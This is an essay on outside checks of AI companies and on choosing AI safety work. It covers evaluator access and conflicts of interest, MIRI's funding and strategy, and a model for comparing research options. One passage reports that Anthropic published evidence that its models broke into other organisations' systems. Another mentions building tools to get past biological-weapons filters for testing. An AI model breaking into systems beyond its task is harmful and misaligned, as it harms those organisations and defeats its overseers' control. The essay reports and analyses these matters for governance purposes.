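Better access makes a clean report more reassuring. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company has a serious hidden problem. If evaluators with wide access would find such a problem 80% of the time, and they never raise false alarms, the chance that one remains after a clean report is

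(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%.

If the company chooses the evidence and the evaluators would find the problem only 30% of the time, the figure is about 7%, which is not much better than before the evaluation.

The UK AI Security Institute has different strengths, since taxpayers fund it and it can draw on government experts in weapons and hacking. Shah says government institutes partner with almost all the leading companies and understand fairly well what is happening inside them, which helps the institutes inform politicians. But no law lets the British institute demand access or block a release, so it relies on companies to cooperate. It has also mostly tested models, which shows what they can do but reveals little about how managers weighed the results. And the government it serves wants AI companies to invest in Britain, so public funding does not remove every commercial pressure.

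Shah warns that giving outside evaluators details of dangerous biological tests could create a new risk, because some of them probably have weaker security than Google. Companies also have reason to protect research methods that would help competitors. These are legitimate reasons for secrecy, but a company can also use them as excuses to hide something embarrassing, and only someone who has seen the redacted material can tell the difference.

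### Scorecards, embedded evaluators and audits

Outsiders can produce scorecards without inside access to the companies. Shah's favourite is AI Lab Watch, where Zach Stein-Perlman closely reads companies' policies and safety reports and compares what the companies did. Shah hopes that companies might eventually compete for a good score, but in late 2025 he was not sure that the scorecard was having any useful effect yet. The project could also easily stop, because it depends on one part-time researcher.

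The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. A minister can understand these grades quickly, but an average can hide the one weakness that matters, and the panel depends mostly on public documents and what companies choose to tell it. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, notes Amodei's concession in September that Anthropic's long reports have the same limitation because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

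Partly for this reason, Amodei pledged that month to give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they could check the company's training and report incidents. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and Shah had earlier described central banks' close supervision as almost exactly the model he would want. Unlike a bank, however, an AI company can end the arrangement, because it is voluntary.

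Under its November agreements, OpenAI says it will give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to "some of the same internal resources" as its researchers, depending on what each assessment needs. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of organisations but argues this falls well short of the employee-level access Altman promised. Somebody planning to behave badly could also wait until Apollo's four-month project ends. At Anthropic, METR's autumn assessment gave outsiders unusually deep access, but it began a month before the pledge and ended in October, so it was not the ongoing presence Amodei described.

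Anthropic has carried out some of its other new duties. It published a long risk report in August and met one of its safety goals in October, almost three months early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the goal was to build an internal system that could find ways past its biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The work is useful and its result is measurable, but Anthropic both set the target and judged whether it was met.

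Laws could make outside checks harder to withdraw. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028. Their effect will depend on what the auditors have to check. Anthropic already plans a yearly outside review of whether it has followed its own policy, but the review covers procedures, not whether the policy kept anyone safe. An auditor with the same task could pass a company that followed weak rules. The 2028 start is also late if insiders such as Christiano are right that the greatest danger may come within three years.

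Congress might override state laws before then. Calvin criticised Anthropic for circulating a draft federal bill that would have replaced significant parts of those laws, though Amodei's November essay opposed broad federal pre-emption. Amodei also proposed that governments or licensed outside organisations test new models, and that regulators be able to block both releases and training. This would address cases where managers know the risk and go ahead anyway, which voluntary access cannot do.

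### The outsiders' own interests

The evaluators have conflicts of interest too. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to the company, and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some staff from AI laboratories. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or who are related to, living with or in a relationship with anyone there, but it doesn't bar reviewers who have friends there.

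METR's *Featured Research* states that it takes no payment for its evaluations, but that companies give it free use of their models. The greater danger is that a company may stop inviting an evaluator who embarrasses it. Anthropic didn't do this after METR's critical review in May, and gave it much wider access in August. But one case can't rule out the pressure, and an evaluator might soften a finding without quite noticing.

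A small number of donors fund independent safety work, and some of them have invested in the laboratories. Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supports the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), was an early investor in Anthropic. So was Jaan Tallinn, another major donor and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The institute still condemned Anthropic in November for racing towards AI that improves itself. But a researcher with only two or three possible funders has reason to avoid offending any of them. Goodfire sells tools for examining models, so the laboratories it might assess are also potential customers, and Anthropic has invested in it.

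People also move between AI laboratories and the outside groups that study them. METR began as a team inside Christiano's Alignment Research Center, and it now assesses OpenAI while Christiano sits on the committee that oversees safety at the company. Three researchers left Epoch AI in 2025 to found Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI systems. Such moves spread knowledge, and an evaluator who has never worked on large models may not know where to look for problems. But someone who hopes to work at a laboratory may hesitate to criticise it, especially when the job comes with valuable shares.

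Other interests encourage alarm. Researchers who warn of catastrophe need to raise money and have reputations to protect, and one who has given such warnings for 20 years would find it painful to be wrong. There is also a selection effect, as in the laboratories, because people who stop believing in the danger tend to leave for other work.

A useful test for both sides is whether they publish findings that go against their interests. METR did so in May, when it criticised a company it depends on for access, and again in November, when it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models had been low. Anthropic did so when it published evidence that its models had broken into other organisations' systems. Such findings deserve more weight than a laboratory's reassurances or a campaigner's warnings, which we would expect to hear whether or not they were true.

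Governments could reduce some of these conflicts by charging laboratories a fee and letting a public body choose and pay the evaluators. A laboratory could then no longer drop an evaluator for criticizing it, and evaluators would depend less on a few donors. But for some years the public body would have to hire from the same small group of people, who trained and worked together and mostly learned to test models in the same way.

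## What each view implies for choosing safety work

In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to give MIRI for its research on highly reliable agent design. A grant of $1.5 million a year for two years would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. But few people outside MIRI had the background to judge the work, and most of those who tried were not impressed.

Open Philanthropy reviewed five recent results that MIRI considered noteworthy. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student assessed four of them. They did not see the fifth, a method called logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted to keep it confidential. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Amodei, also reviewed papers. With one clear exception, the reviewers thought the work was difficult but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what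 a bright graduate student might produce unsupervised in one to three years. They also agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years.

MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have enough time to discuss the work with its researchers. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews were weak evidence against its work. But Open Philanthropy saw no compelling alternative to asking reviewers, and it gave MIRI $500,000 instead of the larger grant.

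### How Dewey used other people's opinions

Daniel Dewey, who had helped run the review, argued in 2017 that if the programme were very promising, more AI researchers would have become strong advocates for it. He considered whether they were ignoring it for social reasons, because MIRI was outside academia and its papers read differently from academic ones. But the reviewers had mostly described the papers accurately, which people who dismiss work out of prejudice often fail to do. AI researchers had also taken up other topics MIRI had proposed, such as how to build systems that accept correction.

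Dewey also gave an example that counted against his own argument. He was fairly sure that MIRI had made a significant advance in decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, mostly because he had talked to a few philosophers who had seriously evaluated it. Yet it had far fewer advocates among professional philosophers than he would have expected, so a field can neglect good work. He didn't attribute AI researchers' lack of interest in highly reliable agent design to neglect, because most of those who had looked at it closely had not been persuaded. When judging expert opinion of a neglected idea, it therefore helps to know how many experts have studied it, because lack of interest from the rest is weak evidence.

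He estimated about a 20% chance that the programme, once mature, would significantly help researchers build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. If they did a reasonable amount of other research, his estimate fell to about 10%, because he expected other methods, particularly training on human reasoning, to solve many of the same problems. He based his decision on the 10% estimate. Both estimates assumed the same quality of work from MIRI, but that work was worth less if other research was likely to make it unnecessary.

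MIRI's confidence also influenced him. He considered its researchers thoughtful and said it would be a mistake to give their views as little as a 1% chance of being closer to the truth than his. He therefore deferred to both sides. The mainstream's lack of interest lowered his estimate, but MIRI's confidence kept it from falling very far.

He thought a 10% chance of significantly helping with a problem this serious was worth some money, especially as other funders were likely to neglect the work and MIRI could spend more straight away. But he mainly hoped his grants would bring AI researchers into safety, and the programme attracted few. He wanted enough of the research to continue that people could learn whether it applied to real systems, and that other researchers could come across it and perhaps become advocates. MIRI was already about the right size for this, so he was ambivalent about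 funding its growth.

Later that year, Open Philanthropy increased its support anyway, recommending $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* attributes the decision largely to an outstanding machine-learning researcher's very positive review of logical induction, a result the outside academics had not seen. Open Philanthropy's advisers were still sceptical on balance. But the funder was looking for a modest chance of something extremely valuable, and one careful, well-qualified admirer is stronger evidence of such a chance than the average opinion would suggest. However, a funder that asks enough reviewers will eventually find an admirer for almost anything. If each reviewer has a 5% chance of loving a worthless result, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 reviewers will love it.

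### MIRI's change of strategy

MIRI later moved away from this research. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI said that its top priority was now public communication and policy change, because it had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments would agree to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

In June 2024 MIRI parted ways with its Agent Foundations team, which had worked on the theory. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team but increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's conclusion about where to put its effort was now close to its critics', but it reached that conclusion because it thought time was running out. Dewey, by contrast, doubted that the theory would ever apply to real systems.

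A commenter on the announcement asked why MIRI would drop this research while campaigning for a pause, since the point of a pause is to use the extra time for something. Someone replying for MIRI said that its leaders did not have enough hope in this research, though they still funded some other alignment work. Another commenter first thought the split was a mistake but, after talking to the team, decided that its members would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. Researchers who think independently can therefore lose support even at an organisation outside the laboratories.

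By 2025, MIRI had about seven people working on communications and a separate policy team, and it kept only a small amount of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). It expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and planned for about $8 million in 2026, with more going to outreach than to research. Most of the research budget was for policy. In November 2026, MIRI's recent updates were still mostly news commentary and policy work, including a memo on China's willingness to cooperate on AI.

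Donors have supported the new strategy. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports that the fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including matching funds, against a target of $6 million. Dustin Moskovitz then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million. Together these sums would cover about two years of MIRI's planned spending. Moskovitz has also funded Anthropic, the kind of company MIRI wants governments to stop. These figures don't show how much money the whole field has.

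### A model for comparing kinds of work

A simple model helps explain how MIRI could become more worried about AI and yet do less of the research it had once thought essential. The value of adding one more team to some kind of safety work is roughly

value = R × s × q,

where R is the chance of a catastrophe, s is the share of that chance due to the cause the team works on, and q is the chance that the team averts a catastrophe that would otherwise have come from that cause.

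Suppose safety failures have three causes. Developers may lack a theory they need, which theoretical research addresses. They may know how to fix a problem but not apply the fix, which work inside a laboratory can help change. Or they may not notice a problem, which outside testing can find. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that one more team has a 1% chance of success in theoretical research and a 2% chance in either of the other two kinds of work.

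Maya largely trusts established researchers. She puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and attributes 20% of it to missing theory, 50% to known fixes that nobody applies, and 30% to unnoticed problems. For her, a team inside a laboratory is worth

0.10 × 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.001,

which means that it lowers the overall risk by 0.10 percentage points. Tom thinks the field does not understand what it is building. He puts the risk at 60% and splits it 70%, 15% and 15%, so a theory team is worth

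0.60 × 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.0042,

or 0.42 percentage points. Ruth also puts the risk at 60%, but her main worry is that companies overlook problems in their own models, and she splits the risk 10%, 30% and 60%.

| Person | Risk of catastrophe | Theory | Inside a laboratory | Outside testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 10% | 0.02% | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| Tom | 60% | 0.42% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Tom, if a theory team's chance of success is 0.1% | 60% | 0.042% | 0.18% | 0.18% |
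| Ruth | 60% | 0.06% | 0.36% | 0.72% |

Maya should work at a laboratory and Tom should work on theory. But if Tom decides that a theory team has only a 0.1% chance of success, theory goes from his best option to his worst, even though he is just as worried as before and still thinks most of the danger comes from missing theory. Ruth distrusts the laboratories as much as Tom does, but she should choose outside testing.

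The total risk scales the value of every option equally, so it cannot change their order. If Maya raised her estimate from 10% to 60% and kept the same split, each kind of work would be worth six times as much to her, but she should still work at a laboratory. For someone choosing between kinds of safety work, why they distrust the laboratories matters more than how much. The level of distrust matters more for other decisions, such as whether to work on AI safety at all.

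Maya and Tom also need very different evidence before they should switch. Tom should prefer theory to laboratory work if a theory team's chance of success is above about 0.43%, while Maya should prefer it only if that chance is above 5%.

A campaign for an international halt is a fourth option. It might prevent a catastrophe from any of the three causes, so its value is R × q. If one more team of campaigners has a 0.5% chance of success, the campaign is worth 0.05% to Maya and 0.30% to Tom. Tom would still prefer theory if a theory team had a 1% chance of success, but at 0.1% he should join the campaign. MIRI's reasons fit this pattern, since it lowered its estimate of the chance that technical work would succeed in time and raised its estimate for policy work.

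The model also has serious limits. Nobody can tell from experience whether a theory team's chance of success is 1% or 0.1%, and Tom's choice depends on the difference. The causes overlap, because developers who lack a theory may not know which problems to look for. The model also assumes that each kind of work can succeed without the others. Rice and Manheim found that three of the four arguments for highly reliable agent design include the claim that aligning AI smarter than humans is impossible without it. If that is true, testing and laboratory work may achieve little until someone finds the theory, and adding up separate contributions would understate the theory's importance. The fourth, more modest argument gives a newcomer no reason to prefer this research to anything else.

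### Who would do the work otherwise

The model treats a new team as a pure addition, but a person who takes a job often replaces someone else. Suppose a laboratory would otherwise have hired a safety researcher who is 80% as good as Maya. By taking the job, she adds only a fifth of its value, or 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.10. That is no more than the value of a theory job that would otherwise have stayed empty. People who could do unusual work might therefore do more good by choosing it, even if they think the more popular work is more important. Dewey made a similar case for giving MIRI some money, since he expected other funders to ignore it.

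In practice it's hard to know who else would have taken a job. The person Maya displaces may do useful safety work elsewhere, in which case she has added more than a fifth. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (80,000 Hours, 2023, substantially revised August 2024) says replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. It discusses the idea mainly because some people excuse harmful jobs by arguing that somebody else would do the same work anyway, which it finds unconvincing. A company that offers someone a job probably expects them to do it better than the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that laboratories are short of talented people.

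### Why a field needs several approaches

The best choice for one more person also depends on how many people already do each kind of work. Suppose the second team doing one kind of work is worth half as much as the first, the third is worth a third as much as the first, and so on. Maya and Tom would then both spread their teams across all three kinds of work. With nine teams, Maya would get the most value by putting five inside laboratories, three in outside testing and one on theory. With 13, Tom would get the most by putting seven on theory and three on each of the others.

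A newcomer should look for work that has fewer people than it deserves. Suppose Maya is a newcomer who largely trusts mainstream researchers. If she thinks six of the nine safety teams are already at laboratories and nobody is working on theory, she should still consider theory.

Having several approaches also protects a field from shared mistakes. Open Philanthropy thought it useful for some people to study how standard methods could go wrong, and that MIRI might be especially well suited to this because it was unusually pessimistic. Diversity helps only if the unusual work is good enough to have a realistic chance of finding something. Without that requirement, a field could justify funding any eccentric idea.

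Leaders of AI safety and related fields who met in February 2026 could each name up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14, well behind advocacy and policy. Attendees who wrote memos for the meeting broadly agreed that the field lacked talented people rather than money, so a newcomer's choice of work may now matter more than a donor's choice of grant. One attendee complained that most AI safety fellowships act as internships for the laboratories. If so, a newcomer who takes the easiest route will often end up at a laboratory without having decided that the work there is the most useful.

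### The dispute over working inside laboratories

Some people think safety researchers should not work at AI companies at all. They often agree that the researchers there do good work but worry about what the companies use it for.

*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies make more useful products, and that research into dangerous capabilities may give other people ideas for building them. It also argues that safety researchers probably can't invent general methods fast enough to keep up with engineers who are making the systems larger and connecting them to more of the world.

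Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a well-known method for training models to produce answers that people prefer, supports part of this objection. Many people regard it as an alignment technique, and it has helped developers control their models. But it also made the models much more useful and arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but admits that people strongly disagree about which research does.

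We can extend the model to find how large a speed-up would cancel the benefit. Suppose Tom thinks losing a year of preparation would raise the risk by five percentage points. He values a laboratory safety team at 0.18 points, so the team would do more harm than good if it brought dangerous AI forward by more than about 13 days. If Maya thinks a lost year would add one point, her limit is about 36 days.

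An ordinary team probably has a much smaller effect than that. On Lifland's estimate, even Anthropic's six-week delay set dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days, and one safety team usually has less effect than a whole training run. But a few inventions may have very large effects. If one safety team in 28 invented something that brought dangerous AI forward by a year, the average speed-up would be 13 days, enough to cancel the benefit Tom expected. The risk is therefore greatest for research that could make models much more useful, and smaller for work such as protecting their weights from theft.

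Speeding up progress may also have some benefits. If the world's supply of computing power keeps growing whatever researchers do, slow progress now could lead to a more sudden jump later, when developers put that power to use. 80,000 Hours also thinks an unusually responsible company might reduce risk by staying ahead of less careful ones. AI companies benefit when people accept these arguments, so outsiders should want good evidence for them.

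Laboratories offer safety researchers resources that are hard to get elsewhere. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* mentions computing power, money for contractors, and access to models that may be well ahead of anything the public can use. Research on how to supervise very capable systems benefits from all of these. But researchers can't always count on them. In 2023 OpenAI started a team to solve alignment for superintelligence within four years and publicly promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured. The following year both team leaders resigned, and one, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI then disbanded the team.

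Some people 80,000 Hours consulted also warned that staff at a laboratory may come to take the risks less seriously because their colleagues do. High pay and shares that vest over several years make it harder to leave, and until May 2024 OpenAI used financial pressure to stop departing staff from criticising it. Governments and independent evaluators may also hesitate to hire someone who still owns shares in a company they oversee.

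80,000 Hours bases its advice mainly on the job. It recommends that people who would be good at safety research, security or designing safety policy consider doing that work at a laboratory. It advises against jobs that mostly make models more powerful or the company more successful, including sales, communications and recruitment, unless applicants trust the company's leaders a great deal. People in those jobs might speed up AI without working on any of the three causes in the model.

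This advice is sensible for someone like Maya but less clearly right for Tom, because the recommended safety jobs mostly use methods he expects to fail. Ruth could spend a few years at a laboratory learning where problems go unnoticed before moving to outside testing, provided she gives up her shares when she leaves. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* gives examples of people who have used inside knowledge elsewhere. Jade Leung, once OpenAI's governance lead, became chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project. 80,000 Hours also tells current staff that their unusual influence may disappear soon.

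### Deferring about work while forming a view

Someone new to the field can't settle these questions before choosing a job, but they can take an experienced researcher's advice about what to work on first without adopting all of that researcher's beliefs. An experienced researcher may know which projects are practical, who supervises well and which questions others have already answered. Researchers get much better feedback on these things than on how likely a catastrophe is or what would cause it.

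It helps to ask people who disagree. Maya could ask a laboratory researcher, an outside evaluator and a theorist which project they would give her and what result would persuade them to stop working on their own approach. But their advice may be less independent than it looks. Shah and AI Lab Watch's Stein-Perlman both gave 80,000 Hours feedback on its guide to working at laboratories, so if they and the guide give the same advice, it shouldn't count as three separate opinions. 80,000 Hours also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

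How long a newcomer should spend learning depends partly on when AGI arrives. In 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, released in May 2026, Todd considers three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to decades of little progress. He argues that not everyone should plan for the earliest date. A senior official may have more influence now than she ever will again, while a new graduate may have little to offer for several years. The graduate can accept an expert's forecast that AGI is probably near and still spend two years learning, because she won't be useful until then. Skills used in several kinds of work, such as training and examining models, are the safest to learn first because they will still be useful if she changes her mind about which cause matters most.

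She can also write down her own estimates for the model before asking for anyone else's, and keep them separate from the ones she reaches after hearing other views. Dewey published his reasoning in this spirit. He expected parts of it to be wrong, though he didn't know which, and thought readers would learn more from a clear record of his beliefs than from months of further revision.

The estimates are most useful if she decides in advance what would change them. If a laboratory left a working fix unused for a year, she should attribute more of the risk to known fixes that nobody applies. If outside testers keep finding serious flaws that staff missed, more of the risk comes from unnoticed problems. If a failure keeps returning after developers have seriously tried to remove its suspected cause, they may be missing a theory.

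Staff inside a laboratory can see these signs more easily, but they also have more reason to explain them away. 80,000 Hours suggests employees keep friends outside the company, stay in touch with the wider safety community and save enough money to be able to leave. It also warns applicants to expect a company's staff to give accounts that are mostly sincere but one-sided.
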